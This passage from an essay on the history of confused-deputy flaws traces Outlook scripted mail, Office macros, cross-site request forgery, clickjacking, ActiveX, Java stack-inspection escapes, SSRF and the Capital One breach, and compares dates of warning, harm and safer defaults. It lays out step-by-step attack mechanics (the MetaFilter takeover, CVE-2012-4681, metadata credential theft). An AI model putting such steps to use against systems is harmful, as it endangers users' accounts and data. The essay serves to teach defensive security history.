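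A better explanation is that the feature was valuable, because companies had built thousands of products and internal tools on Outlook's interface. Sinofsky recalls that breaking them went against Microsoft's emphasis on compatibility. ILOVEYOU made it riskier to leave the interface alone. An analyst's note from Directions on Microsoft, *New Outlook Patch Prevents Spread of E-Mail-Based Viruses* (2000), lists Microsoft's potential liability among the reasons for the update.

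### The Trustworthy Computing memo

On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo entitled "Trustworthy computing", which put security ahead of new features. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted it as the company's third security initiative in a year and thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top of the company. About 7,000 programmers were to stop development that February for security training.

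Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* names the ILOVEYOU, Code Red and Nimda worms as what prompted the memo. Sinofsky, in *060. ILOVEYOU*, describes a less prominent warning from a National Research Council committee that worked on trustworthy information systems from 1996 and included a Microsoft employee. He says its 300-page report was widely influential "once the commercial world caught up".

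Gates cited the Outlook update as an example of good practice. The Register responded that it had taken "years of grinding public humiliation" to get a simple change. Dan Kusnetzky, an analyst at the research firm IDC, made a criticism much like Hardy's when he told Swoyer (2002), in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*, that Microsoft had patched one application after another rather than reconsider the architecture that left them open to attack.

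### Macros until 2022

Microsoft had started to restrict macros well before the memo. Word 97 could warn users about them, and Word 2000 by default ran only macros with a digital signature from a source the user trusted. That default did not last, and by 2022 a user who opened a document from the internet with an unsigned macro saw a security warning and could run the macro with one click on Enable Content.

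In February 2022, Microsoft announced that it would remove that button for files from the internet. Windows labels such files with a "mark of the web", and five Office programs, including Word and Excel, would block macros in files with this label. The rule resembles the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues proposed because it depends on where a file came from, not on what the macro does. Companies could still use macros in their own documents.

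The change began to reach users in April, but Microsoft withdrew it in early July without telling them. On 6 July, a customer, Vince Hardwick, noticed that the old button had returned and asked about it under the original announcement. According to Office Watch, a Microsoft employee confirmed the reversal nine minutes later, and Microsoft notified administrators the next day. At that point, the company explained only that it had acted "based on feedback". It started blocking macros again on 27 July, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default*.

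That was almost 27 years after Concept. Sophos' *That didnt last Microsoft turns off the Office security* points out that administrators could already turn on the same block themselves, so the technology was not what held Microsoft back at the end. The most likely reason is the one Sinofsky gave for Outlook, that business customers depended on the feature. In 2000 he said that millions of people used Office's customization features, for everything from student grades to large automated business processes. The reversal in 2022 fits this explanation, although Microsoft did not specify what the feedback was.

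The pressure to act also eased for a time. Antivirus software began detecting the early macro viruses, changes to Office made new ones harder to write, and other kinds of malware overtook them. F-Secure describes Concept, once extremely widespread, as almost extinct. Macros later became a common way to install ransomware. In *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Microsoft gives this as a reason for the block.

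### The dates for macros and scripted mail

| | Public warning | First documented harm | Safer default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macros in documents | 1989 | Summer 1995 | July 2022 |
| Mail sent by scripts through Outlook | March 1999 at the latest | March 1999 | 2001 |

For macros, the warning was Highland's paper, the harm was the Concept virus, and the safe default was the block on macros in files from the internet. Word 2000's stricter setting could arguably count as the default instead, which would shorten the delay after Concept to about four years. But Microsoft later went back to letting users run unsigned macros with a click.

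CERT/CC's advisory on Melissa publicly described the scripted-mail method while the outbreak was still under way. Someone may well have described it earlier, in which case Microsoft had longer to act. Microsoft offered a fix in June 2000, five weeks after ILOVEYOU, but it protected only people who installed it. Protection became the default about a year after ILOVEYOU, when Microsoft released Outlook 2002 in 2001. That version blocked dangerous attachments from the start, as Microsoft's *Taking Steps to Secure Outlook* confirms.

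## Browsers and forged requests

On 9 May 2000, five days after ILOVEYOU, Sitaker (2000) posted *"ClientSideTrojan" bug* to the Bugtraq mailing list, describing another way to act in a stranger's name. Sitaker wrote that many web-based systems suffered from "a confused-deputy problem". The deputy was the web browser. Melissa and ILOVEYOU had to run a program on the victim's computer, but in this attack the victim only had to look at a web page. The attack is now usually called cross-site request forgery, or CSRF.

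### A forged request, step by step

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser stores and sends back with each later request to that site. The cookie usually contains a long random number that identifies the person's session. Without the cookie, people would have to enter their passwords on every page.

Zeller and Felten (2008), in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*, describe how an attacker could have used this to take over accounts on MetaFilter, a discussion site with over 50,000 users. Suppose Alice is a member:

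1. Alice logs in to MetaFilter, and her browser stores the cookie.
2. She then visits a page that an attacker controls. The page tells her browser to load an image, but the address it gives is that of MetaFilter's page for updating a profile, with the attacker's email address filled in.
3. The browser cannot know whether an address leads to an image until it has loaded it, so it sends the request.
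4. Because the request is going to MetaFilter, the browser attaches Alice's cookie.
5. MetaFilter receives a request from Alice's session and replaces her email address with the attacker's.

The attacker could then use MetaFilter's "Lost Password" page, which emailed a member's current password to the address in the profile. The attacker would not know whose profile had changed, but could find out by forging a second request that made Alice add the attacker to her contacts.

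Browsers already had the same-origin policy, which stops one site's page from reading another site's data. But it did not stop a page from sending a request to another site. The attacker did not need to read MetaFilter's reply, so the policy did not prevent the attack.

### The cookie as ambient authority

The parts of this attack correspond closely to the parts of Hardy's story:

| | Tymshare | MetaFilter |
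| --- | --- | --- |
| Deputy | the compiler | Alice's browser |
| Who makes the request | a user at a terminal | the attacker's page |
| Designation | the name (SYSX)BILL | the address of the profile page |
| Authority | the home files license | Alice's cookie |
| Who checks the authority | the operating system | MetaFilter |

The cookie is ambient authority because the browser attaches it to any request for MetaFilter, no matter which page caused the request. The attack works without the attacker's page reading or requesting the cookie. Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues describe the attack in the same terms in *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection*. Saved passwords and security certificates are other examples of ambient authority, since browsers also send them automatically. According to Zeller and Felten, the root of the problem is that a site can tell from a login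 which browser sent a request, but not whether the user wanted to send it.

A forged request comes from a stranger and harms the user, whereas at Tymshare the user made the improper request and the company lost its records. But the attacker still names a resource that only the deputy may use, and capabilities prevent this kind of attack. Sitaker suggested them as the ultimate solution. If a web address worked as a capability, only people entitled to change Alice's profile would know the address for doing so. He also saw that this would fail on the web of 2000, because addresses leaked into server and proxy logs and to any site that a page linked to.

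### Warnings before 2008

Sitaker was passing on a warning from the makers of Zope, a system for building and managing websites. Zope's *Client side trojan issue* describes an administrator who logs in to a web server's control panel and later opens a link from an email. The linked page sends the browser back to the control panel with a command to delete the main web server. The attack worked when Zope's developers tested it on Netscape's server software and some web-based mail services. They explained that the web had ways to check a person's identity and permissions, but not their intent. They doubted that a real solution existed.

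Auger (2008), in *The Cross-Site Request Forgery (CSRF/XSRF) FAQ*, traces the discovery from Hardy to the Zope post. Weimer (2007), replying to the announcement of that FAQ, pointed out that RFC 2109, the cookie standard from February 1997, already mentioned the attack. The standard also contained a remedy. If a page made a browser contact a second site without giving the user a chance to review the address, as happens with images, the browser was not to start or continue a session with that site. Browser makers did not follow this rule.

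Even specialists overlooked the warnings. In June 2001, John Percival told the Bugtraq mailing list that people could attack message boards by posting images with chosen addresses. Smith (2001) replied that this seemed "kind of obvious" and wondered why nobody had come across it before. Sitaker had described the same flaw on the same list thirteen months earlier.

Percival's message prompted Peter Watkins to give the attack its current name. Writing as Peter W (2001), he said in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* that message boards were the tip of "a rather large iceberg". Filtering the images that people post would not help much, because an attacker can put the same image in an email or on any other website. The image's address can also look innocent and redirect the browser to the harmful one. The site that carries out the action therefore has to check that the request came from its own form.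 Watkins had taken classes in expensive, widely used tools for building web applications, and none of them had taught this.

Zeller and Felten found that little had changed by 2008. They looked at about ten popular websites and found serious vulnerabilities in four:

| Site | What an attacker could have done | When the site fixed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MetaFilter | Take over a member's account | Within two days of the report |
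| YouTube | Do nearly anything as the user, such as join the user's "Family" list and watch private videos | Before publication |
| ING Direct, a savings bank | Open an account in a customer's name, add the attacker as a payee and transfer money out | Before publication |
| The New York Times | Learn the email address of any logged-in reader who visited the attacker's page | About a year after the report |

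ING's encrypted connection offered no protection, because the forged requests travelled over it like any others. Zeller and Felten thought the most plausible explanation for such flaws was that developers did not know about the attack, or believed that their defences against cross-site scripting also covered it. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets malicious code into a site's own pages. A search of the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library supports their explanation, having found 72 papers on cross-site scripting and four on cross-site request forgery. But ignorance does not explain the delay at The New York Times, which had known about its flaw since September 2007. Zeller (2008), in *Popular Websites Vulnerable to Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks*, records that the newspaper fixed it only after he and Felten announced their findings.

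### The attack on Mexican bank customers

Zeller and Felten disclosed flaws but did not report that anyone had used them against real customers. Documented victims are harder to find. In *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, Barth, Jackson and Mitchell (2008) give the example of David Airey. An attacker supposedly set his Gmail account to forward his mail, which led to the loss of his website's domain name, but they add in a footnote that Airey later repudiated the incident. Burns (2005) wrote in *Cross Site Reference Forgery* that people had exploited the attack in some form since before 2000. That may well be true, but the statement is too general to date a first incident.

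The best candidate is an attack on customers of Banamex, one of Mexico's largest banks. It followed two disclosures. In February 2007, the Symantec researcher Zulfikar Ramzan (2007) described "drive-by pharming", in which a web page makes a visitor's browser change the settings of the visitor's home router. The new settings change where the router looks up websites' numerical addresses, so that a bank's name leads to a fake site. Ramzan and his colleagues had working code for three brands of router, but the attacker had to guess the router's password. His 2007 slides, *JavaScript Breaks Free*, list no known attacks on real users.

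In August 2007, a researcher called hkm (2007) disclosed that a single forged request could change the settings of 2Wire routers, the most popular routers in Mexico. The internet provider installed them without a password.

Criminals were using a flaw in these routers by December. eduardomx (2008), a blogger on the computer emergency team of Mexico's national university, says the team learned of the flaw because someone was already exploiting it, and issued a warning that month. Trend Micro's *Targeted attack in Mexico DNS poisoning via modems* describes a January 2008 email that claimed to contain news about a drug trafficker. It included an image whose address was a command to the router. Once the recipient opened the message, the router would send anyone who typed Banamex's address to a fake site. Help Net Security's *Sample drive-by pharming attack* quotes Symantec's description of another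 version, disguised as an electronic greeting card. Arias (2008), writing from Mexico's domain-name registry, confirmed the attack on Banamex customers and had received some of the emails himself weeks earlier.

These accounts are good evidence of a real attack but weak evidence of its harm. None gives the number of victims or the amount stolen, and Trend Micro's figure of more than 2 million refers to users at risk. The accounts also differ on the flaw. American Banker's *New Breed of Exploit Attacks Mexican Bank* reports that the attackers used the routers' default logins, although hkm had found that there was no password. The blogger insists that the flaw from December was new and let attackers bypass the router's authentication.

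In each version, the attacker used the browser's position inside the victim's home to reach a router that the attacker could not reach directly, and no cookie was necessary. That position is also ambient authority, because it applies to every request the browser makes. Watkins had warned about this in 2001 with the example of an image that deletes a database behind a company's firewall.

### Secret tokens

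The oldest common defence is a secret token. When a site sends Alice a form, it includes a random value that she does not see, and it rejects any submission without that value. An attacker's page can still make her browser submit the form, but the same-origin policy stops the page from reading the token. A request to change her profile must now include the token as well as the cookie that the browser adds automatically. Watkins suggested single-use tokens, and noted that they would interfere with the browser's back button.

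Zeller and Felten recommended a simpler version, in which the site puts the same random value in a cookie and in the form, then checks that they match. The site does not have to remember any tokens, and people can keep several forms open at once. The site also has to make changes only in response to POST requests, which most forms use, and never in response to GET requests, which browsers use to load pages and images. Requiring POST is not enough by itself, because a script on the attacker's page can submit a form.

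The website's developers have to do all of this work for every form. Barth and colleagues found that even tools designed to help had flaws. One, NoForge, added the user's token to every link on a page, including links to other sites. If a message board had used NoForge, anyone who posted a link could have collected the tokens of the people who clicked on it.

Developers also tended to leave login forms unprotected, because a visitor who has not logged in has no session to tie a token to. This allows what Barth and colleagues call login CSRF, in which the attacker secretly logs the victim in to the attacker's own account. For example, a dishonest merchant could log a customer in to the merchant's PayPal account during a purchase, and the customer would then add a credit card to it, believing the account was their own.

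Zeller and Felten wanted web development frameworks to include tokens and turn them on by default. That would protect sites whose developers had never heard of the attack, but only if the sites used such a framework.

### The Origin header

A site can also check where a request came from. Browsers usually include a Referer header (the misspelling is part of the standard), which gives the address of the page that caused the request. Watkins called checking it "the 90% solution". If the site accepts requests without the header, attackers can arrange for the browser to leave it out, but if it rejects them, it turns away some legitimate users.

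In April 2008, Barth and colleagues measured how often browser requests arrived without a correct header giving the address of the previous page. They spent $200 on online advertisements that made each viewer's browser send test requests to their servers, and they collected 283,945 observations. On unencrypted connections, the header was missing or wrong for roughly 3 to 11 percent of users, too many for most sites to reject. On encrypted connections, the figure was only 0.05 to 0.22 percent. The difference suggests that network equipment, which cannot normally alter encrypted traffic, was removing the header. The likely reason was privacy, since the address can reveal what a person searched for or the name of a confidential project.

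They therefore proposed an Origin header that identifies the site a request came from but not the page. Browsers would send it with POST requests, using the value "null" if they could not determine the origin, so an attacker could not suppress the header. In their test, the network rarely removed it, and it was missing from fewer than one in 2,000 unencrypted POST requests. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, planned a version that would also list any redirects, exposing the innocent-looking images that Watkins described.

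The Origin header works only if browser makers send it and websites check it. Barth and colleagues wrote the check in three lines of a web server's firewall settings, and it also covers login forms. It misses forged GET requests on sites that still let GET requests make changes, and it does not protect sites whose developers do not know they should check.

### SameSite cookies

With both tokens and the Origin header, the browser still attaches the cookie, and the site has to recognize the forgery. The alternative is to keep the cookie from reaching the site. RequestRodeo, a 2006 tool that Zeller and Felten discuss, did this by removing login information from suspicious requests on their way to the site. Shema and Toukharian (2013) proposed at the Black Hat security conference letting sites control when cookies accompany requests from elsewhere.

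In 2016, Chrome introduced such a control, a label called SameSite that a website can put on a cookie. The browser never sends a cookie labelled "Strict" with a request that another site caused. This is inconvenient if Alice follows a link from an email to MetaFilter, because she will appear to be logged out. The browser does send a cookie labelled "Lax" when the user follows an ordinary link to the site, but not when another site's page loads an image or submits a form. Either setting would have stopped the attack on Alice's profile.

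The browser makes the check, and the developer only has to add a word to the cookie. However, "Lax" does not protect a site that makes changes when someone follows a link. Neither setting distinguishes between two parts of the same site, such as a company's shop and its discussion forum, so an attacker who controls one can still forge requests to the other. SameSite also would not have protected the Mexican routers, which did not rely on cookies.

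### Chrome changes the default

At first, SameSite, like the earlier defences, protected only sites whose developers had heard of it. In May 2019, Google announced that Chrome would treat every cookie without a SameSite label as "Lax", which would give even abandoned sites some protection. Sites that needed their cookies sent with requests from other sites would have to label those cookies "None" and use an encrypted connection.

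Zeller and Felten had already found, by accident, that a browser's default could stop some forged requests. The attacks on MetaFilter, YouTube and The New York Times did not work in Internet Explorer, because version 6 and later withheld some cookies from sites that had not published a privacy policy in a particular format. Microsoft had introduced the rule to limit tracking by advertisers.

Many legitimate services depended on the old behaviour. For example, an online shop may send a customer to a bank's page to confirm a payment, and that page then submits a form back to the shop. If the form arrived without the shop's cookie, the shop would not recognize the customer. Logins through another company's account and tools embedded in other sites had similar problems. Some older versions of Safari treated "None" as "Strict", so a site that added the label for Chrome could stop working for iPhone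 users.

Google introduced the change gradually from February 2020, rolled it back in early April to avoid disrupting essential websites during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and resumed in July. To keep logins working, Chrome also temporarily let an unlabelled cookie accompany a form submitted from another site during the cookie's first two minutes. The new default was close to what the cookie standard had required in 1997, but by 2020 browser makers had to apply it to websites that had been built without it.

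### Clickjacking

In September 2008, the researchers Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman drew attention to clickjacking, an attack that gets past both tokens and the Origin header. The attacker's page loads a real site in a frame (a window within the page), makes the frame invisible and places it over something the user will want to click. Alice thinks she is clicking a button to play a game, but her click lands on MetaFilter's button for deleting her account. The request comes from MetaFilter's own page, so it has the correct token and origin.

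Clickjacking is the same flaw, but the authority comes from the user's click. A click normally shows what the user intends, but here the attacker decides what it applies to. Someone had already reported the danger of transparent frames to Mozilla in 2002. In February 2009, a clickjacking prank spread through Twitter by making people repost a link labelled "Don't Click".

By then, Microsoft had released a test version of Internet Explorer 8, in January 2009, that let a site forbid other sites to display it in a frame. Other browsers adopted the same option. Sites had to request this protection, just as they had to add their own tokens. Chrome's change in 2020 also helped, because browsers do not send a cookie labelled "Lax" when one site loads another in a frame, so Alice's click would land on a page where she was not logged in.

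### The dates for browsers

| | Public warning | First documented harm | Safer default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forged requests | February 1997 | December 2007 | 2020, in Chrome |
| Clickjacking | 2002 | February 2009 | 2020, in Chrome, for sites that rely on cookies |

The 1997 date depends on counting a few sentences in a technical standard as a warning. The Zope page of May 2000 is the first full description among these sources, and it still came more than seven years before the attack in Mexico.

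The attack in Mexico does not explain the new default, which came twelve years later and would not have protected the routers. Google presented the change as an improvement in security and privacy, not as a response to a particular attack. A default that does address the router attack arrived in late 2025, when Chrome began asking for the user's permission before a public website could contact devices on the user's own network.

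## Browser plug-ins and cloud services

In the attack on Alice's MetaFilter account, the browser misused its own authority. From the mid-1990s, a web page could also use the authority of plug-ins, programs that companies wrote to add features such as games and video to the browser. A plug-in ran on the visitor's computer, often with far more authority than the page that called it, so it too could become a confused deputy.

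### ActiveX controls

Microsoft's plug-in was the ActiveX control, a component that Internet Explorer could load into a page. CERT Coordination Center's *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000), a report on a meeting of twenty invited experts, explains that a control could do anything the user could do. It did not run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits a program's access to the rest of the computer. Once a control was on the computer, scripts on web pages could try to operate it.

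*Scripting Security Hazards*, a Microsoft help page for developers that seems to date from late 1996, warned that a program can be safe when a user operates it but unsafe when an untrusted script does. For example, a malicious script could use Word to delete files or install macro viruses. Microsoft therefore required developers to vouch for their controls by marking them "safe for scripting", which meant promising that even a malicious script could not use them to cause harm.

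To keep that promise, each developer had to make sure that a control behaved well whatever commands it received and in whatever order. Developers gave the mark freely. One speaker at the workshop counted 94 controls on his Windows NT computer and found the mark on 64 of them.

Some of those marks were mistakes. Microsoft had marked a control called Scriptlet.Typelib safe in Internet Explorer 4 and 5, although it could create and change files on the user's disk, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft scriptlet.typlib ActiveX object unsafe for scripting from Internet Explorer* (2002). In August 1999, Microsoft released a patch that removed the mark, but many people did not install it, and an email virus called KAK exploited the control widely. Another control, also marked safe by mistake, let scripts operate Office 2000. CERT's *Office 2000 UA Control incorrectly marked safe for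 scripting* (2000) warned that a web page or an email could use the control to turn off Office's macro warnings.

The experts at the workshop called this "repurposing" and thought it a much greater concern than controls written to do harm. Digital signatures did not prevent it, because a signature proves who made a control but not that the control is safe. An attacker could offer visitors an old, flawed control with a genuine signature from a company they trusted.

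Microsoft blocked flawed controls with the "kill bit", a Windows setting that stops Internet Explorer from loading a particular control. Microsoft's *Not safe not dangerous* (2008) explains that the browser checks for a kill bit before it checks whether the control is safe to script. Kill bits worked, but someone had to find each bad control and add it to what amounted to a list of forbidden controls, much like the list of forbidden file names that Hardy rejected for the compiler.

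Microsoft's *Script and IE Security Part Two* argues that if scripts had simply been turned off for everyone, users would have turned them back on every time, because much of the web did not work without them. In October 2006, Internet Explorer 7 introduced a compromise called ActiveX Opt-In. As Microsoft's *ActiveX Security* describes, the browser disabled controls that other software had installed until the user approved them, unless the controls were on a pre-approved list.

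### Java's stack inspection

Sun Microsystems designed its Java language with untrusted programs in mind. From the start, applets (Java programs embedded in web pages) ran in a sandbox that kept them from opening files or connecting to any computer except the one they came from. *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* (Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues, 1997) reports that developers complained these limits ruled out too many useful programs, such as a word processor that could save documents.

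Browser makers wanted to give some applets more authority than others, but applets ran alongside Java's trusted library code, and the two constantly called each other. An applet that was not allowed to open a file might get a library routine to open it. The library might also call an applet's code while the library's privileges were in force, which Wallach and colleagues call a "luring attack".

Netscape, Microsoft and Sun all adopted a method called stack inspection. While a program runs, the computer keeps a list, the stack, of routines that have started but not finished. If an applet calls a library routine that calls a second one, all three are on the stack. Before a sensitive operation, such as opening a file, Java searches the stack from the newest routine to the oldest. Wallach and Felten (1998), in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*, set out what happens at each routine:

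1. If the security policy does not give the routine's code the necessary permission, Java refuses the operation.
2. If the routine has explicitly vouched for the operation, Java allows it and stops searching.
3. If the routine has explicitly given up the permission, Java refuses the operation.
4. Otherwise, Java moves on to the routine that called this one.

If the search reached the end of the stack without a decision, Netscape's version refused the operation, while Microsoft's and Sun's allowed it. In all three versions, code could authorize only operations it had permission to carry out itself. Sun's version used a command called doPrivileged for this.

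Fournet and Gordon (2002) write in *Stack Inspection* that searching the whole stack is meant to prevent confused-deputy attacks. They give an example similar to Tymshare's. A library routine displays text on the screen for applets and also writes to a log file. When an applet calls it, the write fails because the applet is on the stack and is not allowed to write to files. The routine's programmer therefore has to vouch for that one write.

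Tymshare's compiler could have worked the same way, vouching for the statistics but not for the debugging output. This resembles switching hats but has a safer default, because the operation fails if a programmer forgets to vouch.

Wallach and colleagues also considered capabilities, which suit Java well because a program cannot forge a reference to an object. But capabilities would have required a new library and stopped existing applets from working, whereas stack inspection let those applets run unchanged.

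Stack inspection checks only routines that are still running. Fournet and Gordon imagine a trusted routine that gets a file name from an applet and then displays that file. The applet's code has finished and left the stack by the time the trusted routine opens the file, so the check succeeds. The trusted routine has used its own authority to open a file that the applet chose but could not open itself.

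### How trusted code defeated the check

In practice, Java's library did not always search the whole stack. To save the time of searching and the effort of vouching, the library's programmers let some routines skip the search if their immediate caller looked trustworthy. In *Hardening Java's Access Control by Abolishing Implicit Privilege Elevation*, Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues show how this could go wrong. Suppose a library routine can open any file and skips the search whenever other library code calls it. That is safe as long as the other code uses it only to open harmless files. But if someone later adds a library routine that passes on any file name it receives, an applet can call that new routine to open any file.

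The original routine has not changed, and the new one looks harmless. The compiler at Tymshare became dangerous in the same way when the staff gave it a license for an unrelated purpose. Java's programmers knew of the risk and in some places left comments telling others not to reorganize the code.

In August 2012, attackers used trusted library code to escape from the sandbox. The public catalogue of security flaws lists the vulnerabilities as CVE-2012-4681. The attack affected Java 7 and worked as follows:

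1. The applet got a library routine to find SunToolkit, an internal class (a unit of Java code) that applets were not allowed to use.
2. It then got trusted code to call SunToolkit's getField routine, which gives access to private data in other classes. This routine vouched for its own work, so the stack search stopped there.
3. The applet used that access to give itself full permissions, and turned off the security manager, the part of Java that enforces the checks.

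The attacker could then run any program with the user's authority, and the user only had to visit a web page. CERT Coordination Center's *Oracle Java JRE 1.7 Expression.execute() and SunToolkit.getField() fail to restrict access* (2012) attributes the flaw to breaking two rules of secure programming, one of which forbids privileged code from leaking sensitive information to untrusted code. Stack inspection worked as designed, but getField used its own privileges on behalf of callers that it should have rejected.

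In April, the research company Security Explorations had already reported what seem to be the same weaknesses to Oracle, which by then owned Java. On 23 August, Oracle told the company that it had fixed them in its main code and would include the fixes in a future update, as Security Explorations' *[SE-2012-01] information regarding recently discovered Java 7 attack* (2012) records. The attack became public on 26 August, and Oracle released an emergency update four days later. Most of the delay therefore came from the release schedule, not from the difficulty of the repair.

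In January 2013, the CERT Coordination Center's *Java 7 fails to restrict access to privileged code* (2013) warned that another flaw in Java 7 let attackers run any code they chose. In February, Facebook and Apple disclosed that attackers had infected employees' computers through flaws in Java.

For *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 public exploits (working attack programs) and reduced them to 61 distinct ones. According to the later paper on shortcuts, 36 percent of the exploits combined a confused deputy with a routine that treated callers differently. That paper also cites figures from the network company Cisco, which attributed 87 percent of web exploits to Java in 2013 and 91 percent in 2014, though these figures cover every kind of Java flaw.

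Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues then rewrote Java's library so that code almost always had to elevate its privileges explicitly. They measured no loss of speed on a standard set of test programs. Speed may have justified the shortcuts when Java was new, but it was a poor reason to keep them.

### Click-to-play and the end of plug-ins

After the attacks, browser makers stopped letting pages start Java on their own. With click-to-play, a plug-in does not run until the user clicks on it. Opera already offered this as an option in 2012. In January 2013, Firefox began to require a click for every version of Java, and Oracle changed Java to ask before running an unsigned applet. These changes blocked attacks that hid an applet in a page, but an attacker could still persuade people to click, so Sinofsky's doubts about Outlook's warnings apply here too.

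Browser makers took the decision about whether to run plug-ins away from users by removing support for them. In September 2013, Google announced that Chrome would drop its old plug-in interface. Fewer than one in ten Chrome users had run Java in the previous month, so the change would affect far fewer people than a ban on Office macros. Chrome turned the interface off by default in April 2015 and removed it that September. Microsoft released its new Edge browser in July 2015 without support for ActiveX, and Firefox dropped Java in March 2017. Flash, Adobe's plug-in for video and games, lasted until the end of 2020.

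Security was only part of the reason browsers dropped plug-ins. Google also blamed them for crashes and complicated code, and by then browsers could play video and run games without them. Once applets were gone, few programs used Java's stack inspection, and Oracle permanently disabled the security manager, which relied on it, in Java 24 in March 2025.

### Servers that fetch addresses for strangers

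A server can also be a confused deputy if it makes connections at a stranger's request. FTP, an old standard for transferring files, let users tell the server where to send data. They were supposed to give their own address but could give any other. In July 1995, a researcher writing as Hobbit described how to exploit this in the "FTP bounce attack". Someone barred from a site could make another organization's FTP server connect to it, and the connection would appear to come from that server. The usual fix was to make servers send data only to the user's own address.

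Server-side request forgery, or SSRF, is the web's version of this problem. Many websites fetch an address that a user supplies, for example to import a photograph. If the site accepts any address, the user can enter the address of a machine inside the company's network that the site's server can reach but the user cannot. Cross-site request forgery works similarly, but the deputy is the victim's browser. Alexander Polyakov presented SSRF attacks on business software at the Black Hat security conference in 2012.

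Cloud computing made these attacks more valuable. A server that a company rents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) can get information about itself from a metadata service. If the company has assigned the server a role, which is a set of permissions, the service also provides temporary credentials for using those permissions. Only the server can reach the service, and until late 2019 Amazon required no other proof that a request was legitimate. The role was therefore ambient authority, available to any request from the server.

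Researchers publicly warned about this well before the largest known loss. In August 2014, Andrés Riancho showed at Black Hat how an attacker could use a flawed web application to get credentials from Amazon's metadata service and then move further into a company's account. In October 2016, the programmer Colin Percival warned that the service gave out credentials without authentication.

### The Capital One breach

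On 17 July 2019, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub told Capital One, a large American bank, that someone might have posted its data there. The FBI arrested Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, twelve days later. The bank estimated that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, as CircleID's *Woman Charged With Capital One Data Theft Affecting 106 Million* (2019) reports. The exposed data included about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers.

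According to the criminal complaint, the intruder got in through a misconfigured web application firewall, a program that screens requests to a website. CRN's *10 Things To Know About The Ex-AWS Worker* summarizes the complaint's account of three commands that obtained Capital One's credentials, listed its storage folders and copied data from some of them. Cayosoft's *FBI charges former AWS engineer in Capital One breach* quotes the complaint as saying that the credentials belonged to an account whose name ended in "WAF-Role", which suggests they were the firewall's own.

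The complaint does not explain how the first command worked. In August 2019, Amazon told Senator Ron Wyden that it believed the attacker had used SSRF. It attributed the breach to the firewall's configuration and to permissions that were probably broader than Capital One had intended.

If that account is right, the firewall was a confused deputy only for the first command. After that, the intruder had the credentials and could use them directly. The role gave access to a list of more than 700 folders. Least privilege would have limited the loss, because a firewall has little need to read credit card applications.

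Thompson allegedly wrote a program in late March to scan AWS customers for the same misconfiguration, according to WIRED's *Everything We Know About the Capital One Hacking Case So Far*. The indictment mentions more than 30 organizations besides Capital One and accuses her of using some of their servers to mine cryptocurrency, according to Fortune (2019). A jury convicted her of wire fraud and computer crimes in June 2022.

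### Google's header and Amazon's new service

Google had protected its own cloud customers several years earlier. From about 2013, version 1 of its metadata service required each request to include a special header, a labelled line that a program adds to a web request. A legitimate program can easily add the header, but an attacker who gives a website an address to fetch usually cannot make the website add it, because an address has no place for a header. Microsoft's Azure cloud service introduced a similar requirement in 2017.

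Google therefore adopted the rule before any known major loss from its metadata service. However, the test version of the service did not require the header and stayed available for years. In 2018, the researcher André Baptista found an SSRF flaw at Shopify, which hosts online shops, and used the test version to get credentials. He reported the flaw, and Shopify paid him $25,000. There was no known victim. He had to find a way around the header, which shows that it mattered.

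It is less clear whether a header alone would have protected Capital One. A misconfigured firewall may pass on a stranger's entire request, including any headers. Amazon designed its new metadata service, IMDSv2, with this in mind and released it on 19 November 2019. A program now has to go through these steps:

1. It asks for a token using a PUT request, a type that websites seldom use when they fetch an address.
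2. The metadata service returns a secret token, which lasts for up to six hours.
3. The program includes the token in a header whenever it asks for information.

The service also refuses to issue a token if the request has a header that proxies commonly add when forwarding requests. By default, the reply containing the token cannot travel beyond the server that asked for it.

Amazon released IMDSv2 less than four months after Thompson's arrest. In October 2019, Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company for not protecting customers against SSRF. Amazon may have been working on the new service before the breach, but the pressure to release it had grown.

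IMDSv2 was optional at first because existing software relied on the old version, so customers who took no action remained as exposed as before. Amazon made IMDSv2 the default for servers launched through the quick-start menu on its website in November 2023, and for new types of server from mid-2024.

### External IDs

Amazon's documentation uses the term "confused deputy" for another problem, which arises when customers give an outside company access to their accounts. Suppose Alice hires a company to analyse her AWS costs. She creates a role in her account, allows the company to use it, and tells the company the role's name. If Mallory, another customer of the company, learns or guesses that name, she can enter it as her own. The company then uses its authority to read Alice's account and shows Mallory the results.

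Amazon's solution is the external ID. The company gives each customer a different identifier, and Alice adds a condition to her role that requires her identifier. Whenever the company uses a role, it must send the identifier of the customer it is working for. If Mallory enters the name of Alice's role, the company sends Mallory's identifier and AWS refuses the request. The identifier does not have to be secret, because its purpose is to show whom the company is acting for. Tymshare's compiler had no way to show whom it was acting for when it opened a file.

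The company has to choose the identifiers itself. If customers could choose them, Mallory could enter Alice's. In 2020, the security firm Praetorian reported that many vendors had made this or similar mistakes. Amazon cannot easily correct such errors, because it sees only the identifier and does not know which customer made the request.

Amazon's own services can also become confused deputies. In 2022, Nick Frichette of the software company Datadog found that he could make AppSync, a service for building applications, use roles in other customers' accounts. AppSync was supposed to check that a role belonged to the customer who named it, but he bypassed the check by changing the capitalization of a label in the request. Amazon fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

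### The dates for plug-ins and cloud services

| | Public warning | First documented harm | Safer default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ActiveX controls | About 1996 | 1999 | October 2006 |
| Java applets | 1997 | August 2012 at the latest | January 2013 |
| FTP bounce | July 1995 | Unclear | Late 1990s, on many servers |
| Amazon's metadata service | August 2014 | Spring 2019 | Mid-2024, for new types of server |
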